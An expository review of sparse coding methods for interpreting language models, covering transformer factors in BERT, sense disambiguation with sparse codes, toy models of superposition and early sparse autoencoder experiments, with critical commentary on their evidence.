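A rotation has no size to choose and keeps all the information in the vectors, but it gives nearly every word a non-zero value on every axis, so the reader has to decide which values to ignore. A dictionary sets many values to zero but loses some accuracy. Researchers also have to choose its size, which ranged from 225 to 3,000 atoms in the main studies, and two runs may not produce the same atoms. Rotations are not always exactly repeatable either. ICA starts from a random rotation, and its result also depends on the number of steps, with Yamagiwa and colleagues' distance ratio rising from 1.42 after 100 steps to 1.55 after 10,000.

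A decisive comparison would need human judges, the same vectors, and the same number of non-zero values per word for both methods. Park and colleagues used the same vectors but did not meet the other two conditions, and neither Zobnin nor Yamagiwa and colleagues used human judges. Taken together, the results of these studies support orthogonal rotation as a first step that takes little compute. Every orthogonal rotation that Park and colleagues tried raised the distance ratio, and none changed the similarity or analogy scores. Liu and Han recommend ICA for the same purpose in current language models. They suggest that its few hundred or few thousand directions can show where a much larger dictionary is worth training.

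## Sparse coding of BERT's hidden states

The fixed vector for "apple" has both technology and fruit factors, whichever kind of apple a sentence is about. A contextual vector could in principle have only the factors that fit the sentence. Yubei Chen and Bruno Olshausen, who had worked with Zhang on word factors, studied this with Zeyu Yun and Yann LeCun by applying dictionary learning to BERT base, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. They presented the work at a workshop in June 2021 and called their dictionary's atoms transformer factors.

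Most earlier studies of BERT's layers used probing, which trains a small classifier on the output of one layer to do a labelled task, such as telling nouns from verbs, while BERT itself stays the same. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains the information needed for the task. Yun and colleagues repeat three objections to this method: the usual tasks are too simple to show what the model can do, a probe can only confirm a category chosen in advance, and it is hard to tell where in the network the information arises. Dictionary learning uses no labels, so it can find patterns that nobody was looking for, although a person still has to recognise them.

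### One dictionary for every layer

Each layer of a transformer adds its own result to the vector it receives. If x_l is a word's hidden state after layer l, and g_l is what that layer computes, then

x_l = x_(l−1) + g_l = x_0 + g_1 + g_2 + … + g_l

Because of these additions, known as skip connections, a direction added in layer 2 is still present in layer 8 unless a later layer cancels it. Yun and colleagues therefore learned a single dictionary from the pooled hidden states of all the layers. Each factor then has the same direction in every layer, so one can follow it through the network.

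The sum is only approximate because BERT rescales the vector after each addition, which shrinks the older parts. Suppose a hidden state of length 5 contains a factor with a coefficient of 4, and the next layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The new vector has a length of about 7.1, and scaling it back to 5 reduces the coefficient to 2.8. Yun's group observed that strong features from the early layers do persist with a gradually falling weight. The rescaling also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which can slightly change a feature's direction. If the direction changed a lot between layers, a shared dictionary would probably represent the feature as two factors, one fading as the other grew.

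The training method is close to the one for word factors, with the same non-negative codes and FISTA search. Zhang's factors fitted rare words less well than common ones, and Yun and colleagues wanted every word in the vocabulary to contribute equally. Their main change was therefore to weight each hidden state by 1/√f in the dictionary step, where f is the frequency of its word.

Squaring the weighted error turns 1/√f into 1/f. A word that occurs 10,000 times then contributes 10,000 errors with a weight of 1/10,000 each, and a word that occurs 10 times contributes 10 errors with a weight of 1/10, so both have a total weight of 1. (The printed formula, ½‖X − ΦΩA‖², cannot be exactly what they computed. The weight matrix Ω has one row for each word vector and the dictionary Φ has one column for each factor, so the two cannot be multiplied. Scaling each vector's error by its weight would match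 the stated aim.)

They trained for 200,000 steps of 200 hidden states each, which took about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card, compared with two to three hours for Zhang's dictionary. The batches were twice as large as Zhang's, the vectors were two and a half times as long, and the search for each batch of codes ran for 1,000 steps instead of up to 500, although it usually converged within 300. They tried penalty weights λ from 0.03 to 3 and chose 0.27. For a single atom, this shrinks the coefficient by 0.27, a small loss for the strongest activations, which can exceed 9.

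It is less clear which layers they used. Their formulas include hidden states from every layer, but credwood reports in an informal blog note, *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, that in practice they used every other layer. The published examples are consistent with this, as they all come from layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

The size of the dictionary is also uncertain. Yun and colleagues state only that there are typically more atoms than dimensions. Their companion website offers 532 factors, numbered from 0 to 531, which is fewer than the 768 dimensions of a hidden state. Either the website shows part of a larger dictionary, or the dictionary is not overcomplete. If it has only 532 atoms, they could all be at right angles to one another, and the results could not show whether BERT stores more features than it has dimensions.

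### Finding the layer where a factor arises

To see where in the network a factor arises, Yun and colleagues computed an importance score for every factor c in every layer l:

I_c(l) = the average of the 1,000 largest coefficients of factor c in layer l

They plotted each factor's score against the layer number. Factors whose curves peak in the early layers and then slowly fall usually correspond to one meaning of a word, and the researchers call them low-level. Most factors whose curves peak after layer 6 respond either to a pattern within a phrase or sentence (mid-level) or to one that spans a long stretch of text (high-level). The curves of these two groups look alike, so the researchers had to read the top examples to tell them apart.

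The curves are fairly smooth, which they take as evidence that features persist from layer to layer. They also computed the score for the 768 raw coordinates of the hidden states, and those curves showed no particular pattern, so the smoothness does not come only from how the score is calculated. However, neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, and a shared dictionary would tend to give them similar codes.

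The score measures how strong a factor's top examples are, not how often the factor is active. A factor with a coefficient of 8 on 200 words and zero everywhere else scores only 1.6, while a weaker factor with a coefficient of 5 on 1,000 words scores 5. Comparing two factors by this score can therefore be misleading. Comparing one factor across layers is safer because the text is the same, but a peak could partly reflect larger hidden-state norms in that layer. Dividing each coefficient by the norm of its hidden state would remove this effect.

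### The verb "left"

Factor 30 is the researchers' main example of a low-level factor. In layer 0 its top examples contain the word "left" in several senses, including a man who left his family, a left hand, a party's left wing and a left halfback. In layer 2 most of them use it as a verb, though one comes from the name "Lefty", which BERT splits into pieces. In layer 4 all of them use the verb, and Yun and colleagues conclude that "left" now appears only in the sense of leaving or exiting.

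The paper's own list of 15 examples from layer 4 is a little more varied. In 12 of them, someone or something departs. The other three describe a man who left everything to his son in a will, a story left unfinished, and a government that left thousands unemployed. The factor therefore seems to represent "left" as a verb rather than a single sense of it.

The researchers then tested factor 30 on the word "left" in the Brown corpus, about a million words of American English in which linguists marked the part of speech of every word. They compared the factor's coefficients in sentences where "left" is a verb with those in sentences where it is something else. In layer 0 the two groups had the same average. In layer 2 the verb had the higher average, and in layer 4 the gap was wider and the two groups were almost completely separated. If layer 0 is the input vector, as the numbering suggests,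 any factor would have the same average for both groups there, because the other words in the sentence have not yet affected the vector for "left".

To measure the separation, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether "left" was a verb from this one coefficient in layer 4. They compared it with two part-of-speech taggers, one of them BERT base fine-tuned for tagging.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
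|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT base trained for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Factor 30 in layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

It is impressive that one number from a sparse code holds this much information. Yun and colleagues also describe the factor as better than the two classifiers trained on labelled data, but the figures do not support this. Its lead over BERT is 0.2 points. "Left" probably occurs a few hundred times in a corpus of a million words, and if about 250 of these are verbs, 0.2 points is a difference of about one mistake.

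The comparison also favours the factor. The logistic regression used labelled data too, and only had to learn a cut-off for one word, whereas a tagger must label every word in the language. The researchers had also picked factor 30 because its top examples were the verb "left". They don't mention holding out any sentences for testing, though with so little to fit this probably made little difference. A more informative comparison would run the same regression on each of the 768 raw coordinates in layer 4 and report the best result, which would show whether the dictionary separated the verb better than any single coordinate did.

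The other low-level examples are less consistent. In the first version of the paper, Yun and colleagues claimed that all the top words shown have a single sense. In the revised version, they changed this to "nearly all" and described factor 33 as a rare exception. They had labelled it as light in the sense of what makes things visible, but its examples include a light-brown car, a light-industrial building, red-light districts and people portrayed in a sympathetic light.

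Factor 16 is another exception. Its label is "park" as a first or last name, but only 6 of the 15 listed examples are about a person called Park. Three are about the band Linkin Park, and the others include Central Park, the programme South Park, a football ground and visitors to a theme park. This factor may represent the word "park", perhaps with a preference for names. By contrast, factor 47 has a clear theme that doesn't depend on one word, since its examples mention trees and plants in gardens, forests and birds' nesting places.

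### Patterns within sentences

For ten mid-level factors, Yun and colleagues read the 200 words with the largest coefficients, together with their contexts, in each of four layers. They recorded the percentage that matched the pattern they had identified.

| Factor | Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Unit conversion in parentheses | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
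| 42 | Something unfortunate happened | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | Doing or making something again | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 86 | Consecutive years in the name of a sports season | 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.5 |
| 102 | African names | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 125 | A person's name and career before a paraphrase | 15.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
| 184 | Institution with its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
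| 193 | Time span in years | 97.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| 195 | Lists of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 225 | US places written as city and state | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 |

Factor 13, which the researchers call "unit exchange", develops over several layers into a response to conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". In layer 4 the top examples already contain numbers and parentheses, but they are football scores and page references. In layer 6 they are often film casts, with an actor's name in parentheses inside another set of parentheses. Conversions first appear among the top examples in layer 8 and make up almost all of them by layer 10. Researchers would probably not have thought to design a probe for this pattern, so it shows what an unsupervised method can add.

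The layer at which a factor matches its pattern varies widely. Factors 42, 102 and 193 already matched their patterns more than 90 per cent of the time in layer 4, so these patterns did not form in the middle of the network as unit conversion did. An African name is also closer to a category of word than to a sentence pattern. The percentages depend on how broadly the researchers defined each pattern. "Something unfortunate happened" covers a broken foot, a cholera outbreak and a fire on a ship, so it is easier to match than a narrower description.

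The 200 examples are not independent either, because many are overlapping extracts from the same passage. The 15 contexts listed for factor 50 come from only 10 passages, five of which appear twice. A figure of 100 per cent could therefore rest on far fewer than 200 separate passages.

Some of the labels in the appendix are also debatable. The researchers named factor 99 "past tense", but nearly all the past-tense verbs in its examples are about publications, such as a magazine that ranked a song or a record company that released one. One would expect a past-tense factor to include verbs such as "walked" and "broke" too. The researchers named factor 24 "male name", but its top contexts include a mushroom, *Mutinus elegans*, and a dinosaur, *Camarasaurus grandis*. These have little in common with "Robert H. Tucker, Jr." except that all are names in several parts.

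The text used to learn the dictionary limits which factors it could find. The examples read like Wikipedia articles, with section headings, dates of birth, football seasons and music charts. Wikipedia articles often give imperial measurements followed by metric ones in parentheses. A dictionary learned from the same BERT model's hidden states on legal documents or conversations might have had no factor for unit conversion, just as "king" had a bedding factor in word vectors trained on web pages but not in those trained on Wikipedia.

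### Editing the sentences

Reading a factor's top examples shows what it responds to most strongly, but not which part of the context matters. Yun and colleagues therefore edited one sentence and measured the change in the layer 8 coefficient of factor 35, which they named "consecutive adjective". The original sentence describes an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs".

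| Text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives, such as "delightful" and "lively" | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives, such as "annoying" and "boring" | 8.2 |
| New sentence that calls a book "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" | 7.9 |
| "Exhilarating", "ecstatic" and "fun" deleted | 7.8 |
| Neutral words: "natural, smooth, rock, electronic" | 6.2 |
| "Exhilarating", "ecstatic" and "fun" replaced by a placeholder for unknown words | 5.3 |
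| Unrelated sentence about balloons in a game | 0.0 |

The factor doesn't depend on particular words, because using different adjectives hardly changed its coefficient and a newly written sentence also had a high one. The researchers conclude that the closer a text is to the pattern, the higher the coefficient.

The table does not fully support "consecutive adjective" as the name of the pattern. Deleting three of the four adjectives at the start of the list lowered the coefficient only to 82 per cent of its original value, while replacing them with neutral words, which keeps a sequence of four, lowered it to 65 per cent. This suggests that the factor responds at least as much to expressions of opinion as to adjectives in a row. The top examples shown fit this reading, since most come from reviews of films, albums and television shows. A list of adjectives that expresses no opinion, such as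 "a small, round, wooden table", outside a review would test it. None of the researchers' edits does this, because their neutral version still describes an album in the language of a review, and their unrelated sentence has neither a list of adjectives nor an opinion.

Deleting the three adjectives gave a coefficient of 7.8, but replacing them with placeholders gave 5.3. The two texts contain the same real words, so the placeholders must have lowered the coefficient, perhaps because a sentence full of unknown words is unusual. The researchers' method for patterns in longer texts uses the same kind of placeholder.

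### Patterns across long passages

High-level factors respond to something spread over many words, so a reader can't easily tell which ones matter. Yun and colleagues used LIME, a general method from 2016 for explaining the output of a model without looking inside it. They treated one factor's coefficient at one position in a passage as the output to explain, and proceeded as follows:

1. They replaced the words at several random positions with the placeholder and recomputed the coefficient, repeating this many times with different positions.
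2. They recorded each altered passage as a list with a 1 for every word that remained and a 0 for every word they had replaced.
3. They fitted a linear model that predicts the coefficient from this list, with a small penalty on large weights. Altered passages closer to the original counted for more. They measured closeness by the cosine similarity between the list and a list of ones, which is 0.5 for a passage that keeps a quarter of its words.
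4. They kept the positions with the largest weights and repeated the procedure with only those.

The final weights form a saliency map, which colours each word according to its contribution. For example, suppose a factor has a coefficient of 6 on a passage that contains "born", "1901" and "the". Without "born" the coefficient falls to 2, without "1901" it falls to 4, and without "the" it stays at 6. Ignoring the penalty, the linear model assigns weights of 4, 2 and 0. A negative weight means that replacing the word raised the coefficient. The researchers found negative weights hard to interpret.

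The researchers applied saliency maps to factor 322 in layer 10, which responds to the beginning of a biography. Its top examples include the opening sentences of articles about Babe Ruth, Stanley Kubrick and Gary Cooper. The maps give high weights to the name, date of birth, family relations and career. Other factors could represent each of these smaller patterns, so the researchers suggest that the network combines mid-level information to recognise the larger pattern.

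Factor 297, the "repetitive pattern detector", is more abstract. One of its top examples repeats the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head", another repeats a phrase about airline passengers three times, and a third lists four volumes of a music book series. These texts have no subject in common. The researchers suggest that the network detects two or more nearly identical hidden states in layer 10, regardless of what they represent. If so, this factor could not exist in a dictionary for fixed word vectors, because repetition is a property of a passage, not of a single word.

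The evidence for this reading is weaker than for the verb "left". The researchers did not test it by editing passages, for example by copying a random phrase into a text without repetition. Many of the listed passages are also catalogues, technical specifications or bibliographies, so the factor might instead respond to lists, which tend to be repetitive.

LIME is also badly suited to this factor, because a linear model adds up each word's separate contribution, while a repetition exists only if both copies are present. Suppose the coefficient is 6 when both copies of a phrase remain and 0 when either is missing. If all four combinations count equally and there is no penalty, the best linear model gives each copy a weight of 2, so it predicts 4 with both copies and 2 with only one. The map correctly marks both copies as important but cannot show that each matters only because of the other.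 Replacing many words with the placeholder causes a further problem, because it introduces a new repeated element into the passage.

### Selected factors and unchanged activations

The main text of the paper describes 17 factors in detail, about 3 per cent of the 532 on the website. Yun and colleagues acknowledge the risk of cherry-picking and offer the website as a remedy. A reader can enter any factor number and a layer and see the 200 words with the largest coefficients. This is better than publishing only favourable examples, but the researchers do not report what share of the factors have a clear meaning, which Zhang and colleagues had at least estimated for their word factors.

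The 17 factors were probably not chosen at random. None has a number above 322, and a random selection of 17 from 532 would almost certainly include one that did. The examples may come from reading through the factors in order and stopping once there were enough good ones. This would not make the examples wrong, but it means the proportion of good factors cannot be estimated from the paper.

Nobody outside the group judged the factors either, for example in an intrusion test with short passages. Apart from the plot for "left", which includes every occurrence in the Brown corpus, the published examples all come from the top of the activation range, so they give no information about weaker activations. The researchers also don't report how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the hidden states or how many factors are active for a typical word, so it is unclear how much of BERT's representation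 the factors cover.

In all of the experiments, Yun's group either changed the text that BERT reads or only observed its hidden states. The results show that a factor's coefficient rises when a certain pattern is present, but not that BERT uses the factor. If layer 4 separates the verb "left" from the adjective along one direction, later layers might rely on that direction when BERT predicts a missing word, or they might use other information that accompanies it. One way to find out is to remove the factor from the hidden state, run the remaining layers, and see whether BERT's predictions change. Yun's group did not do this test, which has since become common for features in language models.

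The dictionary met some of the objections to probing. It found patterns that nobody had specified, such as unit conversion, and the importance scores suggested the layer in which each one arises. But assigning a meaning still depends on what the reader recognises, as the labels for "park" and "past tense" show. Unlike a probe, which tests whether the network represents a category chosen in advance, a transformer factor is a direction whose category someone has to guess, though labelled data can help.

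### Linking factors to labelled senses

In 2020, Gábor Berend used sparse codes of BERT's hidden states for word sense disambiguation in English, the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. Arora and colleagues had approached this task with fixed vectors and no labels, whereas Berend used contextual vectors and text annotated with each word's WordNet sense.

The method starts from an overcomplete dictionary and a sparse code for every labelled word. It counts how often each sense occurs with each active atom and compares that count with the one expected by chance, as pointwise mutual information does for pairs of words. This gives each sense an association score for each atom. To choose the sense of a new word, the system multiplies the coefficients in the word's code by each possible sense's association scores, sums the products, and picks the sense with the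 highest total.

Suppose one atom is active in 200 of 10,000 labelled words, or 2 per cent. The river sense of "bank" occurs 50 times, so by chance the atom would be active in one of these occurrences. If it is active in 40, its score for that sense is the natural logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected occurrences, about 3.7. The financial sense occurs 100 times and the atom is active in two, as expected by chance, so its score for that sense is 0. If "bank" appears in a new sentence and its code has a coefficient of 1.5 on this atom, the atom adds about 5.5 to the total for the river sense and nothing to that for the financial sense.

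Berend reported a combined F-score of 78.8 on five standard English test sets, higher than several more complex systems from other researchers. This is broader evidence than the result for "left", because the test covers many words that Berend did not select for their clear factors. However, it is evidence about the whole code, not individual atoms. The system could choose the correct sense using dozens of weakly linked atoms, even if a person would recognise none of them as that sense.

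The association scores can also help to name atoms. A researcher can list the WordNet senses most strongly associated with an atom instead of reading 200 contexts and guessing what they share. This works only for meanings that WordNet includes. It has no entry for a measurement followed by its conversion in parentheses, so the scores would be of little use for naming factor 13.

Most sense-labelled text is in English, which makes the method hard to use in other languages. In 2022 Berend tested whether the English labels could be used for 17 other languages without any labelled training text in them. A single model trained on many languages has to divide its capacity between them, so Berend used separate models, each trained on one language or on a few related ones such as Slovenian and Croatian. Berend then learned a mapping that makes their contextual vectors comparable with those of an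 English model, so that sparse codes computed from the mapped vectors could be compared with the association scores from English.

These changes raised the average F-score over the 17 languages from 62.0 to 68.5. The gain reflects both replacing the multilingual model and using sparse codes, so it does not measure the benefit of sparsity alone. The result does suggest that atoms learned from one language's model can carry information about senses in another language. Similarly, Yamagiwa and colleagues found matching axes in the fixed word vectors of seven languages.

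## Toy-data tests of sparse autoencoders in 2022

Nobody knows which features BERT stores, so Yun and colleagues had no correct answer to compare their factors with. In late 2022, researchers got around this problem by using artificial data whose features they had chosen. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, September 2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, December 2022), an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, tested whether a simple autoencoder could recover features that overlap in this way.

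### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained networks to compress a list x of n feature values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed vector h. To reconstruct the features, the model takes the dot product of h with every direction, adds a learned constant and sets negative results to zero. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the researchers assigned.

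Without the ReLU, the network always kept only as many of the most important features as it had dimensions. With the ReLU, the result depended on how sparse the features were. In one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept only the five most important features. As the features became rarer, the network stored extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important features. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

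The simplest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and always output the average value of the other, or it can store both as opposites, with h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second, and the ReLU keeps the other output at zero. Storing opposites gives no error unless both features are present, in which case they partly cancel. If each feature is present with probability p, the expected error is p/3 − p²/4 for storing one feature and p²/3 for storing opposites.

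| Probability that each feature is present | Error, one feature stored | Error, stored as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

Storing opposites is better once p falls below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Elhage and colleagues did this kind of calculation for features of different importance, and trained networks also switched abruptly from one arrangement to another.

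When five equally important features, each present 5 per cent of the time, were represented in two dimensions, their directions formed a regular pentagon. A feature with a value of 1 adds about 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours, and a small negative bias b removes this interference. The researchers suspect that such neat shapes are partly peculiar to their toy networks.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) uses the term superposition for a network storing more features than it has dimensions. It hypothesizes that real networks do this too, which would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The paper suggests three ways to deal with superposition: train networks without it, find the feature directions in an ordinary network after training, or combine the two. It describes finding the directions afterwards as a fairly standard sparse coding problem,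 with the advantage of leaving the network's performance untouched. It predicts that all three would be very difficult for large language models.

### Overlapping features and summed senses

Elhage and colleagues credit Arora and colleagues with the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks. However, the superposition hypothesis differs from linear superposition, the idea that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors.

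Linear superposition means that a word's vector is a sum of several topics, which could be true even if the topics didn't overlap, as with 200 topics all at right angles in a 300-dimensional space. The superposition hypothesis is that there are more features than dimensions, in which case some features must overlap.

The vector for "tie" mixes clothing and sport because training gives the word one vector for all its contexts, so every sense is always present in it. Features in the toy networks share dimensions for a different reason, which is that each one is usually absent and a given input contains only a few. Arora and colleagues' experiment with merged words supports the claim that a word's vector is a sum of its senses' vectors, but it does not test whether features share dimensions. Their finding of about 2,000 fairly stable atoms in 300 dimensions is the part of their work that bears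 on the superposition hypothesis.

### Generating activations with known features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wanted data that resembled the activations of a neural network but had known components. They generated it as follows:

1. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions to serve as the true features, so there were twice as many features as dimensions.
2. They gave each feature a probability of being active. To make some features tend to occur together, they drew these probabilities from a correlated random distribution.
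3. They made the probabilities decay exponentially along the list of features, so that some features were common and others rare, and rescaled them so that an average of 5 of the 512 features would be active at a time.
4. They switched each feature on or off at random according to its probability, and gave each active feature a strength between 0 and 1.
5. They multiplied each active feature's direction by its strength and added up the results.

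The result is a 256-dimensional vector with a known sparse code. Random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the features interfere only slightly.

The correlations between features in the toy data are weaker than the description suggests. A reader pointed out, and Sharkey agreed, that the method correlates only the features' probabilities. Once these are fixed, the presence of one feature gives no information about another. It is also unclear from the description whether the researchers drew new probabilities for every vector. If they drew them only once, the features were independent.

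### The autoencoder and its score

The autoencoder has a single hidden layer with J units, one for each atom:

c = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = Dc

The columns of D are the atoms, each with a length of 1. Training minimises

(1/h)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J)‖c‖₁

where h is now the number of dimensions of x and α sets the weight of the ℓ1 penalty. This network is close to SPINE, the autoencoder that Subramanian and colleagues had trained on word vectors in 2017. It has no cap on the hidden values, and it uses the plain ℓ1 penalty that they had tried and rejected. SPINE also added noise to its inputs. Sharkey and colleagues found that noise could lead to recovery of the true features too, but the right amount was harder to find than the right penalty, so they left it out.

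The loss contains no information about the true features. To check whether the atoms matched them, the researchers used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature f, it takes the cosine similarity of the closest atom d, then averages over all G true features:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_f max_d cos(f, d)

The order of the atoms therefore doesn't matter. The table shows a two-dimensional example with three true features and three learned atoms.

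| True feature | Atom (0, 1) | Atom (0.96, 0.28) | Atom (−1, 0) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.96 | −1 | 0.96 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.28 | 0 | 1 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The MMCS is (0.96 + 1 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.85. The dictionary contains one feature exactly and another almost exactly, but lacks the third. For comparison, 512 random atoms in 256 dimensions would score about 0.19 against 512 random features.

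The score doesn't count atoms that are not the best match for any feature, so a dictionary could contain many duplicate or meaningless atoms and still score 1. An atom halfway between two features at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a dictionary that merges pairs of features can score fairly well without containing any individual feature.

### Varying the penalty and the dictionary size

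With 512 atoms, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost perfectly when the penalty α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Below this range too many atoms were active, and above it too few were. The researchers had not been sure the autoencoder would recover the features, because it might have found other directions that reconstructed the data just as well. This did happen when the penalty was too small, giving low reconstruction error but poor recovery, so reconstruction error alone cannot show whether a dictionary is correct.

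They then fixed α at 0.1 and increased the number of atoms. Recovery remained nearly complete for dictionaries one to eight times the true size, though the MMCS fell slowly as the dictionaries grew. Larger dictionaries also needed a larger α.

Much of this dependence comes from dividing the penalty by J in the loss, which weakens the penalty as the dictionary grows. In the usual form, ‖x − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁, the weight λ equals αh/J. At α = 0.1, λ is 0.05 for 512 atoms but about 0.006 for 4,096. Sharkey later called the division a mistake that had made good settings harder to find.

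The shrinkage that an ℓ1 penalty causes doesn't affect the MMCS, which depends only on the directions of the atoms.

### Guessing the number of features

In a real network, nobody knows the true features or how many there are. The researchers therefore looked for signs of the right dictionary size that can be measured without knowing the true features, and tested them on the toy data.

Dead units are one sign that the dictionary or the penalty is too large. A hidden unit counted as dead if it had not activated in the last 500 batches of 256 vectors. Dead units almost never appeared when the dictionary had no more atoms than there were true features. Of the dictionaries without dead units, the largest one with the largest penalty had exactly 512 atoms and α = 0.177, which is within the range that gave good recovery.

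Plateaus in the losses were another sign of good recovery. As the penalty α rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant over a range and then jumped. The ℓ1 term also plateaued, and recovery was good where the two plateaus overlapped. This method worked better for choosing the penalty than the dictionary size.

The remaining method compares learned dictionaries with each other. Arora and colleagues had similarly merged the results of separate runs to judge their number of atoms. Sharkey and colleagues computed the MMCS between each dictionary and all larger ones. They reasoned that two dictionaries that have both found the true features should match, because there is only one correct set and many possible incorrect ones. Two dictionaries that are both too large should also contain unused atoms that differ. A dictionary that is too small should merge features and so match a larger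 one poorly.

They report that the match was best at the correct size and penalty. Another researcher looking at their plot disagreed, because dictionaries with too few atoms also had high scores, and the highest appeared to be at half the correct size. This is probably because a small dictionary learns the most common features instead of merging several. A larger dictionary contains these features too, so the two match well even though the smaller one is incomplete.

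### The first test on a language model

The researchers then trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters and 256-dimensional hidden states on Wikipedia. In each layer, a small network called the MLP processes each word's vector separately through 1,024 neurons. The researchers trained autoencoders on the activations of these neurons, using about 15 million examples per layer, and looked for the same signs as in the toy data.

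The results were quite different. In the most closely examined layer, no dead units appeared even with 102,400 atoms, and the losses did not clearly indicate the right dictionary size. The MMCS between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions would score only 0.1 to 0.15, so the dictionaries overlapped somewhat, but most of their atoms did not match closely.

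If the lack of dead units meant that the dictionaries were still too small, the model would have more than 100,000 features, over 400 for each dimension of its hidden state. The autoencoders were trained on the 1,024 MLP neurons, though, which makes the ratio about 100 features per neuron. The researchers presented the estimate as very weak evidence, and Sharkey later regretted publishing a number because many readers took it too seriously.

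They listed several possible reasons for the difference from the toy data:

- The autoencoders were too small or had not trained for long enough.
- Real features may vary in direction, or the activations may contain noise.
- MLP activations are mostly positive, whereas the toy features point in all directions.
- The toy data had only twice as many features as dimensions, and its correlations and frequencies may have been unrealistic.

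Insufficient training would explain two of the results. Units that will eventually die may still activate early in training, and half-trained atoms from different runs would not match each other.

Tristan Hume, a co-author of *Toy Models*, commented that Anthropic had been working on very similar methods. The team had also found clear signs of the right dictionary size in the losses on synthetic data, but not on real data.

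### The 2023 update and replications

On 30 April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted *Minor sparse coding update*, slides describing further work from January and February. Their new toy data had 512 features in 64 dimensions, with feature frequencies that followed a power law. They also used a new, tiny language model with six layers and 16-dimensional hidden states, and trained autoencoders on the 64 MLP neurons in its third layer.

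This time, the plots for the toy data and the language model looked much more alike. The researchers very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of which were easy to label. They suspected that the autoencoders in the first report had been severely undertrained. That is plausible, but the toy data and the model had also changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better training.

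The slides list labels for a random sample of 31 atoms, which is more informative than the hand-picked examples in the BERT study. One atom responds to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to commas after numbers, and another to Greek letters. The researchers marked six of the 31 as polysemantic (responding to unrelated things) or possibly so, and one as possibly dead. A few others combine unrelated meanings, such as one that responds to "rational" and to the concept of a terrorist. The researchers assigned the labels themselves and listed comparing the atoms with individual neurons or random directions as a next step.

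In June 2023, another group replicated the toy-data results and published its code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. The group reproduced the results on recovery of the true features, the number of dead units and the match between dictionaries of different sizes. The replication was not fully independent, because the group had asked Sharkey questions and had received some of the data-generating code from Pierre Peigné, who had worked on speeding up the training of these autoencoders. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated the work. Later in June, another post reported a replication on small transformers. Sharkey supervised the project that led to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024).

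### Data that fit the method

The toy data fit nearly every assumption behind the autoencoder. Each vector is exactly a sum of a few fixed directions, all the coefficients are positive, and there is no noise. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find the right dictionary when there is one. This was useful to know, since a method that failed here would probably not have worked on a real network. But the result is not evidence that a language model's activations have this structure, and the replications on toy data have the same limitation.

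In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that trained toy networks can store features in superposition, but Sharkey and colleagues used random directions that no network had learned in their own toy study. When a reader asked why they had not used the directions from a trained toy network, Sharkey replied that random points in 256 dimensions are spread out in much the same way. The reader also suggested using a network that computes with features in superposition and whose true features would be known. Sharkey called this a possible middle ground between toy data and language models.

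Features that often occur together are a more serious difficulty. Suppose features A and B are at right angles, B never occurs without A, and both always have a strength of 1. With one atom for each, the ℓ1 penalty is 1 for A alone and 2 for both together. If the dictionary instead contains A and a combined atom halfway between A and B, the penalty for both together falls to 1.41, and the reconstruction is still perfect. The autoencoder therefore learns the combined atom instead of B. If all features in the 2022 data had been equally common and independent, any given pair would have occurred together in only about one vector in 10,000, so combining them would have had little benefit.

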